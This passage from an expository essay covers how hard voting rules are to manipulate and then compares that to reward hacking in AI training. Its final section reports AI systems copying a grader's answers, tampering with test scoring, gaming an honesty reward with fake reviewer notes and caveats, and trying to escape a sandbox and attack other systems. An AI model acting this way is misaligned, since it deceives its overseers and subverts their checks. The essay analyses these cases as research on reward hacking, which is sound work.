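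Plurality voting limits how much manipulation power any such theorem could guarantee a single voter. Under plurality, one ballot matters only if the two leading candidates are within about a vote of each other, and with n random votes the gap is typically of order √n. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no voter's manipulation power can therefore exceed a constant times 1/√n. If the constant is near 1, this limit is about 1% for 10,000 voters and 0.1% for a million. Their theorem implies that some voter has power of at least order 1/n, and they left open whether the true value is closer to 1/√n.

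### Uniform votes and able voters

Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why even the theorem of Isaksson and colleagues doesn't make computational protection hopeless:

1. It assumes that votes are uniformly random, and real votes may be far from uniform.
2. It covers only neutral rules.
3. It could be that only a few voters are able to find a manipulation efficiently, while most can't find one or don't have one.

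Mossel and Rácz removed the second. This matters more than it may seem, because a rule that treats all voters alike often can't treat all candidates alike. Suppose that 100 voters split into five groups of 20, with the rankings a > b > c > d > e, b > c > d > e > a, and so on round the circle. The five candidates are in identical positions, so a rule that ignores the names of both voters and candidates has no way to choose one. The earlier theorem therefore covers no rule that treats voters equally in the very case evaluated above. (It does cover plurality if one designated voter's ballot breaks the ties.)

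The third reason still stands in general. If a random voter succeeds with probability of order 1/n, there may be only one voter per profile who can manipulate the election. The hardness proofs from 1989 and 1991 concern a particular voter who faces particular ballots, and Isaksson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a different problem from the one they address. For plurality, at least, the worry is unfounded. Mossel and Rácz note that when a plurality profile is manipulable, a constant fraction of the voters can typically manipulate it. With five candidates and a near-tie, about three fifths of random voters support neither leader, and half of those prefer the leader who is behind, so any of them can manipulate the election by switching their vote to that candidate.

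The assumption of uniform votes is the most serious limitation. No theorem of this kind could hold for every distribution because, as Friedgut and colleagues observe, there is always a distribution that produces only non-manipulable profiles. The bounds also fail under much milder departures from uniformity. If 10,000 voters use plurality with four candidates, and 500 of them share one ranking while the rest vote at random, the 500 voters' favourite leads each rival by about 500 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 70. The chance that a single ballot could change the result is then less than one in a billion, compared with roughly one in a hundred when all votes are uniformly random.

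### Coalitions and sharp thresholds

A coalition can overcome a lead that no single voter could. François Durand, a researcher at Nokia Bell Labs, counts a profile as manipulable by a coalition if some voters who prefer a losing candidate to the honest winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots. The coalition can be any size, including half the electorate or more.

*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) uses a model called *perturbed culture*. Each voter adopts the same reference ranking, 1 > 2 > … > m, with probability θ, and otherwise picks a ranking uniformly at random. Impartial culture is the case θ = 0.

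For plurality, the calculation takes a few lines. In a large electorate, candidate 1 gets a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first places. Any other candidate c is preferred to candidate 1 by half of the random voters, a share of (1 − θ)/2. If they all vote for c, they win when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m, which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

With four candidates the threshold is 0.2. At θ = 0.1, candidate 1 has 32.5% of the votes against a potential coalition of 45%. At θ = 0.3, it is 47.5% against 35%. As the electorate grows, the probability that a coalition can manipulate the election tends to 1 below the threshold and to 0 above it, exponentially fast in both cases. (The smooth transition that Mossel and colleagues proved is about the size of the coalition, whereas here the voters' agreement varies.)

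Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, worked out the thresholds for all the standard rules that use rankings. A lower threshold means less agreement is enough to protect the election.

| Voting rule | Threshold for θ | With 5 candidates | With very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| STV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0.09 | 0.20 |
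| Maximin | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Elimination versions of Borda | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Copeland (5 or more candidates) | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.50 | 1 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Perturbed culture is a crude model because it treats voters as one like-minded bloc plus a random remainder, so Durand compared its predictions with two collections of real preferences. The Netflix data contain 11,215 profiles made from 2,243 sets of film ratings, and the FairVote data contain 10,044 profiles made from 162 political elections. The originals had ties or incomplete rankings, which Durand resolved at random several times, so there are far fewer independent cases than profiles.

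With five candidates, ranking the rules by threshold nearly matches ranking them by measured rate of manipulability in both collections. The model predicts that plurality with runoff becomes more manipulable than maximin above nine candidates, and in the Netflix data this happens between seven and eight. The model is less accurate for some rules that depend on the lower places of the ballot. The political elections are markedly less manipulable than the film ratings, so the model is much better at comparing rules than at forecasting how often any one of them is vulnerable.

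### Why STV resists coalitions

Under STV, no coalition could have changed the result in 95.87% of the Netflix profiles and 96.30% of the FairVote profiles. Durand attributes this to most elections having a *super Condorcet winner*. An ordinary Condorcet winner beats every other candidate head to head. A super Condorcet winner also gets more than a third of first places when the ballots are reduced to that candidate and any two others, more than a quarter with any three others, and so on.

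Such a candidate always wins under STV, and no coalition can prevent it. Suppose a coalition wants to elect d instead of the super Condorcet winner, c. It must get c eliminated in some round where k candidates remain, including d. The voters who rank c first among those k prefer c to d, so they aren't in the coalition and their ballots still count for c. This gives c more than 1/k of the votes, which is above the average, so c can't be last.

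An 11-voter election from Durand's 2026 paper illustrates this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | b > a > c |
| 4 | a > c > b |
| 2 | c > a > b |

Candidate a has 4 of the 11 first places, which is more than a third, and beats b by 6 to 5 and c by 9 to 2 head to head. Under STV, c drops out first and a wins. The five supporters of b would like to get a eliminated first, but b and c would then each need at least 4 votes, which with a's 4 makes 12, and there are only 11 voters. Under plurality, b wins the same election with 5 votes, and the two supporters of c can elect a by voting for a instead.

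In perturbed culture, the favoured candidate's expected share in a group of k candidates is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which exceeds 1/k for any positive θ. This is why the threshold for STV is zero. Real elections usually have a candidate with such an advantage. Durand found a super Condorcet winner in 94.05% of the Netflix profiles and 96.20% of the FairVote profiles, and these profiles make up nearly all the cases in which STV resisted manipulation.

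STV does much worse when no candidate has an advantage. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, proved that under impartial culture, in large electorates, a coalition can manipulate STV essentially whenever there is no super Condorcet winner. The probability that manipulation is possible is therefore 17% with three candidates, 50% with five and 91% with eleven. For plurality, Borda and maximin, it tends to 100% even with three. In the Netflix data, the rate for STV stays below 12% with anywhere from three to eleven candidates. This supports the objection to uniform votes, at least for STV and coalitions, because such votes greatly exaggerate how often manipulation is possible.

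All these rates count profiles in which a manipulation exists, however hard it would be to find or coordinate. Durand explicitly leaves computational complexity aside. Since organising thousands of voters is difficult, de Panafieu and colleagues suggest reading the rates as a measure of regret, or how often a group of voters could see afterwards that different ballots would have served them better.

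The low rates also limit how much protection STV's NP-hardness can add. In about 96% of these profiles, a coalition cannot manipulate the result, so a single voter cannot either, however much computing power they have. Hardness could matter only in the remaining 4%, and Walsh's searches for a manipulation by a single voter were usually quick.

### How many honest votes a lie is worth

A manipulation that is rarely possible may still benefit the voter greatly. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of a lie with that of adding more copies of the voter's honest ballot. A rule's *manipulation leverage* is the number of extra copies that always gives the voter a result at least as good as the best lie. This worst-case measure needs no assumption about how votes are distributed.

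In Bitotia, one L supporter can cancel B's one-point lead by burying B. One more honest ballot, L > B > U, would also cancel it, because it gives L two points and B one, so the lie is worth one extra vote. Berker and colleagues proved that under Borda with m candidates, a lie is never worth more than m − 2 extra votes, however large the electorate. They also proved a new quantitative version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a rule treats all voters alike and lets every candidate win under some profile, it can't guarantee a limit below m − 2 for all electorate sizes, so Borda is optimal by this measure.

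Under plurality the leverage is about half the number of voters, and under STV it is n − 1. One of their examples, with 101 voters, shows how STV can give a single lie so much weight:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c > d |
| 1 | d > a > b > c |
| 25 | b > c > d > a |
| 25 | c > d > a > b |
| 49 | d > c > b > a |

If everyone votes honestly, candidate a drops out first and a's one vote goes to b. Then b leads c by 26 to 25, so c drops out next and d wins. If the first voter instead ranks c first, b drops out before c, b's 25 votes go to c, and c beats d by 51 to 50. To guarantee a result at least as good by voting honestly, however ties are broken, the first voter would need 100 extra copies of their ballot, enough to form a majority.

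STV therefore does well on how often coalitions can succeed, but badly on the most that a single voter can achieve by lying. The reverse is true of Borda. This leverage also affects whether a difficult calculation is worth doing. Under Borda with five candidates, a voter who can bring three like-minded neighbours to the polls will do at least as well as with the best possible lie, without having to compute anything.

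## Manipulating with limited information and learned strategies

The results so far nearly always assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot. Real voters have only a poll, a rumour or a memory of the last election. The hardness theorems are only about whether a voter can compute the best ballot. People may also call a voting rule hard to manipulate because voters don't know how others will vote, or because they have no strategy for turning partial knowledge into ballots that improve the result for them on average.

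In Bitotia, an L supporter has only six possible ballots, so computation is easy, but the supporter may lack the information needed to choose among them. Suppose the supporter has heard only that B would win an honest vote. Burying B elects L if B leads L by one point and ties go to L. But if U is one point behind B and L is far back, the same ballot elects U. A supporter who values L at 1, B at 0.8 and U at 0 gains 0.2 in the first case and loses 0.8 in the second, so burying B raises the expected value of the result only if the close race with L is more than four times as likely as the close race with U. If the supporter also knows that almost everyone ranks U last, burying B is safe as long as the other voters are honest.

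Voters could learn such rules of thumb from experience, but only slowly, because one ballot rarely changes the result and voters seldom find out what a different ballot would have done. A computer can learn from simulated elections instead.

### Training networks to manipulate

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically on behalf of a single voter. They chose committee-sized elections, with 5, 6, 10, 11, 20 or 21 voters and three to six candidates, because one voter almost never changes the result of a large election. The networks faced eight voting rules. Four are familiar: plurality, Borda, STV and maximin (which the paper calls Minimax). The others are:

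- **Black's rule**, which elects the candidate who beats every other head to head, if there is one, and otherwise the Borda winner.
- **Nanson's rule**, which repeatedly removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score.
- **Split Cycle**, which deals with circles such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. It discards the narrowest win in each circle and elects whoever is then unbeaten.
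- **Stable Voting**, which chooses among the Split Cycle winners when there are several.

Each network received the voter's utilities, which are numbers for how much the voter likes each candidate, and one of six kinds of information about the electorate. It gave a probability to every possible ranking, and the voter cast the most probable one. For training, the researchers used the full profile of each simulated election, which the networks never saw, to work out in advance which ballots would give the voter the best achievable result. Training then pushed the network to put its probability on those ballots. A typical run used about 600 batches of 512 elections, or some 300,000 elections.

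The score for a ballot is the voter's gain over an honest vote, divided by the difference in utility between the voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. Suppose a voter values three candidates at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and an honest vote would elect the second choice. A ballot that elects the favourite instead scores 0.5, and one that elects the last choice scores −0.5. Holliday and colleagues averaged these scores over at least 4,096 elections for each network and compared the result with the average for an ideal manipulator, who knows how everyone else votes and always casts the best possible ballot.

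All the experiments used three models of voters' preferences. In one, utilities are completely random, so every ranking is equally likely (impartial culture). In the Mallows model, rankings scatter around a shared reference ranking. In the spatial model, voters and candidates are points on a plane, and voters prefer closer candidates.

### Which rules resisted

The Borda rule was easy to exploit, even for networks given only the head-to-head results between candidates. Borda said that his method was "intended for only honest men". Black's rule shares some of this weakness because it falls back on the Borda rule. With random or Mallows preferences, large enough networks learned to gain by manipulating all eight rules using only the head-to-head results, though the gains varied a great deal.

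| Information | What the voter learns | How much it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality scores | Each candidate's number of first places | Useful against plurality, but almost useless against other rules with six candidates |
| Plurality ranking | The order of those scores | About as good as the scores against plurality |
| Majority matrix | Who beats whom head to head | Enough to profit from every rule under two of the three models |
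| Margin matrix | The margin of each head-to-head contest | Substantially better than the majority matrix only for Borda and Black's rule |
| Qualitative margin matrix | The order of the margins by size | About as good as the margins against Borda and Black's rule |
| Sincere winners | Who would win if everyone voted honestly | Useful against STV, but not against maximin or Split Cycle |

Maximin and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules overall. In the spatial model, even the best networks failed to gain by manipulating them or Nanson's rule. That model usually produces a candidate who beats all the others head to head, and all three rules elect that candidate. To change the result, a manipulator has to create a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, for example. Holliday and colleagues infer that chances to do so are rare and hard to learn. This can't be the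 whole explanation, because Stable Voting also elects a candidate who beats all the others, and networks did better against it.

STV resisted the networks for a different reason. An ideal manipulator profits from it more than from maximin or Split Cycle, but networks that knew the head-to-head results captured a smaller part of the available profit. Those results don't determine the order in which STV eliminates candidates. When networks learned who would win an honest vote, they made between 30% and 40% of the ideal manipulator's profit against STV. Against maximin and Split Cycle, the same information led to a loss or almost no gain. STV's resistance therefore depends on voters not having a good forecast of the winner. (Durand's more favourable results for STV are about coalitions, whereas these are about single voters.)

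A network could have avoided an average loss by always voting honestly, which scores zero. One likely reason for the loss is that training rewarded the networks for choosing an optimal ballot but did not penalize worse ballots more heavily.

The average profit from manipulation is small. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, the charts for six candidates and 10 or 11 voters run only from −0.08 to 0.09. How a rule handles ties also matters. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10. This is because an even number of voters allows head-to-head ties, and Stable Voting settles fewer of these elections by lottery than rules like maximin do.

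### The effect of network size

Holliday and colleagues used 26 network sizes, with one, two or three layers of hidden units. The three-layer networks ranged from layers of 32, 16 and 8 units to layers of 512, 256 and 128. With six candidates and the majority matrix as input, these networks have between roughly 8,500 and 330,000 adjustable weights, which is tiny compared with current AI models.

One measure of how difficult a voting rule is to manipulate is the size a neural network needs to learn to do so profitably. Borda is easy to manipulate by this measure too, since smaller networks learned to profit from it than from Stable Voting. Increasing a network's size helped until it was large enough to profit, but the experiments don't establish that profits keep rising beyond that size.

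The ideal manipulator's profit grew as candidates were added, but the networks captured a smaller share of it with six candidates than with three. Testing more than six candidates would need a different method, because the network has one output for every possible ranking. Seven candidates would require 5,040 outputs, and ten would require 3.6 million. Holliday and colleagues planned to try reinforcement learning instead.

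### Why 720 ballots can still be too many

With six candidates, a voter who knows the other votes can use a computer to try all 720 possible ballots, so NP-hardness is irrelevant at this size. The voter's problem is that they don't know how the others will vote.

In a committee of 11 ranking six candidates, the other ten members can fill in their ballots in 720¹⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10²⁸. The six candidates have 15 head-to-head contests, so the majority matrix can take at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 forms. Each form therefore fits about 10²⁴ combinations of ballots on average, and a lie that succeeds with one of these combinations may backfire with others.

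The best response to a given matrix is the ballot with the highest average utility over the profiles that fit it, weighted by their likelihood. One could estimate this by generating random profiles and keeping those that fit. Holliday and colleagues point out that this is feasible for the plurality ranking, which has few possible values, but might need a huge number of samples for the margin matrix. So partial information creates a computational problem separate from the one in the hardness theorems, and training a network solves it approximately in advance.

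No network, however large, can beat the best strategy for the information it receives. Holliday and colleagues don't calculate how much profit that strategy would make, so a low profit against STV could mean either that the head-to-head results are nearly useless for manipulating STV or that the networks failed to learn how to use them. A better learner would help only in the second case.

Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, yet neural networks learned to manipulate it profitably under random and Mallows preferences without seeing the profile. A rule can be hard to manipulate in the worst case and still let a voter gain from a strategy that is right slightly more often than it is wrong.

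### Voting rules that learn too

Both strategic voters and the voting rule can learn. In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) used one neural network as the voting rule and another to produce strategic ballots for about 20% of the voters. Each ballot scored the candidates, and the rule gave each candidate a probability of winning. Even a small change to a score can shift these probabilities, which gives the strategist some feedback. Learning is harder under an ordinary rule because most changes to one ballot don't affect the result.

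Li and colleagues first trained the voting rule on honest votes, then fixed it and trained the strategists against it. The strategists gained even when they knew only their own preferences, and the electorate as a whole did worse. The researchers then trained the rule and the strategists together, so that the rule adapted to dishonest votes. Finally, they fixed the new rule and trained new strategists against it, to test whether it was robust or had only adapted to one set of opponents.

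When voters knew only their own preferences, the new strategists did no better than the ones the rule had been trained against. But voters who knew who would win an honest vote could still partly exploit the rule. The test didn't cover strategists with a better training method, and Li and colleagues leave worst-case guarantees to future work.

### Human voters

Problems much easier than NP-hard ones can deter people. De Panafieu and colleagues cite experiments by Van der Straeten and colleagues (2010) as evidence that the effort of working out an advantageous STV ballot can deter voters from trying. This somewhat supports the premise that voters who can't find a manipulation will vote honestly.

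But here the effort of calculation deters people. They tire of these calculations well before exponential growth would make them hard for a computer, so effort may protect small elections, where the hardness theorems offer no protection. This protection disappears once a voter has a program do the calculations, and Holliday and colleagues give that possibility as one reason to be interested in what neural networks can learn.

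### Language models as voters

Language models might vote on people's behalf or advise them how to vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether such models can find manipulations. It uses 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, divided equally among plurality, Borda, approval voting (where voters approve any set of candidates), STV and Copeland. The model is given the other four ballots, the rule and the tie-breaking order, so it has all the information it needs to find a manipulation. A program tries every possible ballot, at most 120 of them, and records which ones help. Half the elections are manipulable.

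The design also varies the instructions. One prompt asks for an honest ballot, one invites the model to get the best winner it can, one stresses honesty, and one casts the model as an expert in voting theory. The paper reports baselines but no scores for any language model.

As a baseline, a random ballot in the manipulable elections improves the result for the voter 22% of the time. But it moves the winner up the voter's ranking by only 0.05 places on average, compared with 1.26 for the best ballot, because so many random lies backfire. Random ballots succeed more often under STV (30%) than under Borda (13%), so helpful lies are not especially scarce under STV once a manipulation exists, at least in these tiny elections. This fits the view that the networks' difficulty with STV was in determining when to use which lie.

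The benchmark's "false manipulation" measure needs careful interpretation because it counts any dishonest ballot in a non-manipulable election, even one that doesn't change the outcome. Under plurality, where only first choices count, it would include a ballot on which a model reordered only the lower places.

*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models vote, but not whether their votes got them better results. In each run, 100 simulated voters chose among seven parties on a single policy scale, then voted again after seeing the totals. The researchers calculated the *effective number of candidates*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. An even split between two candidates gives 2, and an 80–20 split gives about 1.5.

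| Model | Plurality, before and after the poll | Proportional representation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.89, 2.45 | 2.99, 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.61, 1.48 | 4.84, 2.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.22, 2.27 | 4.40, 2.20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.59, 1.80 | 2.95, 2.15 |

Under plurality, the votes converged on roughly two candidates, as theories of strategic voting predict. But the prompt included a discussion of wasted votes, permission to vote strategically and the name of the likely winner, so the models didn't have to discover the strategy. Votes also became concentrated under proportional representation, where the prompt didn't include likely winners and small parties can still win seats, so some of the movement may simply be a tendency to follow the crowd. The models were small and open-weight, and the strongest models of late 2026 could behave quite differently.

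Matching markets, where participants rank the partners or places they want, provide more direct evidence of profitable lying. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gave language-model agents full information about preferences and quotas. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills places by first choices before it considers second choices, agents who misreported got better matches. Under a more complicated procedure called EADA, agents still misreported, but doing so often left them worse off, even when a profitable lie existed. The study couldn't determine whether they had misunderstood the rules or outsmarted themselves, but in either case the procedure's complexity kept many of them from lying well.

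## Whether counting on learners to miss reward exploits is the same bet

The case for trusting a voting rule that is hard to manipulate depends on three claims: some voter could gain by lying (existence), no voter can work out how (hardness), and a voter who finds no useful lie votes honestly (fallback). A developer who trains an AI system on a flawed proxy reward may be relying on a similar argument, that exploits exist but training won't find them, and that a system that finds none will do the task. The existence claim is about as well supported for rewards as for voting rules, but the hardness and fallback claims are much weaker for learners than for voters. However, developers can change the reward when they notice an exploit, whereas election officials can't change the rule after the vote.

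### Whether exploits exist

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved a rough counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It compares *policies*. A policy specifies how likely the system is to take each action in each situation, and its value, J, is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are a *hackable* pair if the set of policies under consideration includes some π and π′ such that

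J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

That is, switching from π to π′ improves the proxy score but makes the real result worse. If no such policies exist, the pair of rewards is *unhackable*. This is obviously true if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order (they are *equivalent*) or if one of them gives every policy the same value (it is *trivial*).

The theorem is that no other unhackable pairs exist if the set of policies contains an *open set*. Roughly, this means that the set includes at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but nothing else about how the environment works.

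One of the paper's examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or skip it, it has eight policies, and the pair is unhackable. Now suppose it can also clean a room some of the time:

| How often the robot cleans the attic, bedroom and kitchen | Proxy reward | True reward |
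|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 60%, 50%, 30% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100%, 100%, 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Moving from 50% everywhere to the policy that neglects the kitchen raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, so the pair is now hackable. The general proof relies on a policy's value being linear in its *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in visit counts raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't rule this out, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score also contains an open set.

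The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this holds only if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward function can only rank them in the same order (equivalent), reverse them (hackable) or make them equal (trivial). When the visit counts don't lie on a line, one can gradually turn the original reward function into its opposite and stop as soon as two policies become equal. The resulting reward function no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

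Skalse's blog post *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* calls this result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because the partner can be almost identical to the original reward. It is also unclear which theorem applies to a large neural network. A network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are combinations of situation and action, so the policies it can represent may form an infinite set that contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that only some sets of this kind allow such a partner.

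None of this implies that training will find an exploit. The theorems make no assumption about the route training takes, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". If the robot starts at 50% everywhere and raises its proxy score as steeply as it can, it will clean the attic and the bedroom more often and leave the kitchen at 50%. This is the last row of the table, where the true reward also rises.

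*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often optimizing a proxy does harm in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimizing the proxy harder left the true reward below an earlier peak. In the rest, the final policy was as good as any before it. Computational hardness can't explain the harmless cases, because finding the best policy is easy in environments of that size. There was no harmful exploit where the search led, just as there are many elections that no coalition can manipulate.

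### What a hardness proof would have to show

Manipulation is a well-defined problem, so Bartholdi and his colleagues could prove that it is hard. There is usually no proof that reward exploits are hard to find, only the observation that learners haven't found any yet.

A proof would need to specify a family of environments, each with a proxy and a true reward, and a threshold for what counts as an exploit. It would have to cover every exploit in those environments, including ones the designer has never thought of. It would also have to hold in typical cases, and for learners that, like language models, start out knowing a lot about how people write and grade tests. The intended behaviour would have to remain easy to find, or the reward would be useless. Voting has no such requirement, since voters already know their honest ballots.

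Finding the best proxy policy is provably easy in small environments. Karwowski and colleagues use the fact that, in a known environment with finitely many states, the problem is a *linear program*, which computers can solve in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. If the best proxy policy is an exploit, solving the program will find it. But the number of states can be too large for this to be practical. A language model that writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts.

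Other theorems show that learning can be computationally hard:

- *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) constructs environments that no fast algorithm can learn to explore well before it sees any reward, even if it can restart them at will. The proof assumes that a problem about lattices is hard, much like the assumption behind the PARTITION result of Vafa and Vaikuntanathan.
- *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) considers learners that choose among responses using weighted sums of features, and that explore only with policies of this kind. A fast learner of this type would give a fast approximate method for a relative of satisfiability, which would contradict a standard conjecture that such problems take exponential time.

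An exploit could be well hidden in environments like these, but so could a good solution. The environments are also artificial, like the elections in the proofs about second-order Copeland and STV.

It is possible to hide only the exploit. Suppose a grader gives full marks to any program that contains a secret string of 128 random bits. A learner that sees only its scores would have to guess the string, and 10¹⁵ guesses would have about a 3 × 10⁻²⁴ chance of finding it. But a designer who knows about this loophole can remove it, and the loopholes nobody knows about are more worrying. The calculation also assumes that guessing is the only way to get the string. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log. In one run, the model listed the files in its workspace, found one with the grader's precomputed answers,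 and copied them.

Without a proof, developers have to judge hardness from experience. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was harder than expected to make reinforcement learning produce reward hacking in a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The research group suspected that this was because it had trained Qwen 3 models. In other experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized hacking across problems much more readily. If so, the difficulty depends on the learner as well as the reward, and a developer who switches to a new model can't assume that hacking will be as hard to learn.

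Small risks are also hard to measure directly. EleutherAI tried to estimate how likely a model was to produce an exploit while that probability was still tiny. The method starts the model off with reasoning that tends to lead to exploits, then corrects for how rarely the model would reason that way unprompted. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

A low rate of hacking before training may not mean that a model will be slow to start hacking often. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems with known loopholes, and recorded when hacks first made up at least half of a model's attempts. Models that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point.

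Designers can also be wrong about what is possible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, including cases where learners got around constraints in ways their developers had thought impossible. People remembered these stories because they were surprising, so we can't infer from them how common such cases are.

### What a learner does if it finds no exploit

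A voter who gives up looking for a useful lie can still vote honestly, which takes no further effort and is what the voting rule's designers wanted. A learner usually has no such default, because it must discover the intended behaviour through the same trial and error that might turn up an exploit. Dharna and colleagues note that the same optimization process drives both breakthroughs and exploits.

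A learner that misses an exploit may therefore also fail at the task, or settle for something in between. In the training runs of Deng and colleagues, a program earned half a point for compiling, even if it did nothing useful, and three more if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check that the loophole exposed. One program for a grid-colouring problem returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size.

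Exploiting a task can also take less work than solving it. In Thaman's log example, an honest solution takes about eight commands or other tool calls, and copying the answers took two. Thaman also compared standard tasks with harder versions that offered the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the harder ones. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often, although for the models that rarely cheated the increase was too small to be conclusive on its own. Unlike voters, who have to calculate to lie but not to be honest, these agents can often save work by cheating, so the incentive to cheat may be strongest on the difficult tasks where developers most want help.

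Developers can create something like an honest ballot by starting from a policy that already behaves acceptably. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes such a starting policy in its definition of reward hacking. A proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy. In one example, the proxy is the average speed of traffic, the true reward depends on commute times, and the base policy is typical human driving.

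Under this definition, a learner that stayed at the base policy would be safe, just as a voter who finds no manipulation is harmless. But developers train a system further to make it do better than the base policy, and the more it departs from that policy, the less protection the fallback gives.

### Differences that favour the learner

A voter casts one ballot per election, while a learner makes many attempts and gets a score for each. The 325 training runs of Deng and colleagues produced more than 19.3 million attempts, or about 59,000 per run. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular exploit, only about 0.3% of runs that long would miss it.

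Training then reinforces whatever scored well, so a single lucky attempt can lead to many more. Deng and colleagues modelled how rewarding a hack on one problem makes hacks on other problems more likely. Something similar can happen without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often needed several games to discover this, but once they had used it, they were substantially more likely to do so again. (This may partly be because some models are more inclined to cheat in the first place.)

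Average-case hardness would be enough to protect most elections, but it is too weak a standard here because a learner doesn't face a fixed distribution of inputs. It affects which situations it encounters and moves towards those that give more reward. Suppose a game has 30 two-way choices, and one of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible endings contains an exploit. A player who chooses at random will almost never reach it. But if each correct choice raises the score slightly, 31 games are enough to find it, with one game as a baseline and one more to test changing each choice. If the score stays flat until the end, finding the exploit takes hundreds of millions of games on average. An exploit's rarity therefore protects the designer only if the score doesn't rise as the learner gets closer to it.

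Finally, a learner may be able to affect how its work is judged, whereas a voter can't change the counting rule by casting a ballot. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes gaming a fixed evaluation from degrading the evaluation itself, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. Its claims about degradation are conjectures, but METR has observed agents with access to their own tests tampering with the scoring.

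### Differences that favour the designer

Election officials must accept whatever preferences voters have and publish the voting rule, whereas a developer chooses the training tasks and can keep the grader out of the learner's reach. In Thaman's test, restricting file access, making checks stricter and randomizing intermediate results together reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss of success on the tasks.

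A developer can also stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward if the developer knows a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward diverge. Election officials have no equivalent, because they can't control how much effort voters put into voting strategically.

The designer's biggest advantage is the ability to repair the reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026, after the model started writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version that had not yet learned this, changed the training environments and resumed training. By contrast, a manipulated election normally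 stands, and often nobody can tell that anyone lied.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the policy that maximizes a repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy on the true reward. This guarantee covers a learner that optimizes the repaired reward perfectly, so it doesn't depend on the learner missing exploits. Repairing the reward this way is closer to making a voting rule strategy-proof than to making it hard to manipulate.

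But developers can repair only the exploits they notice, and one they miss can affect more than the task where it occurred. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to succeed at its tasks. Lying successfully in an election doesn't usually lead a voter to other kinds of wrongdoing.

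### Hardness as delay

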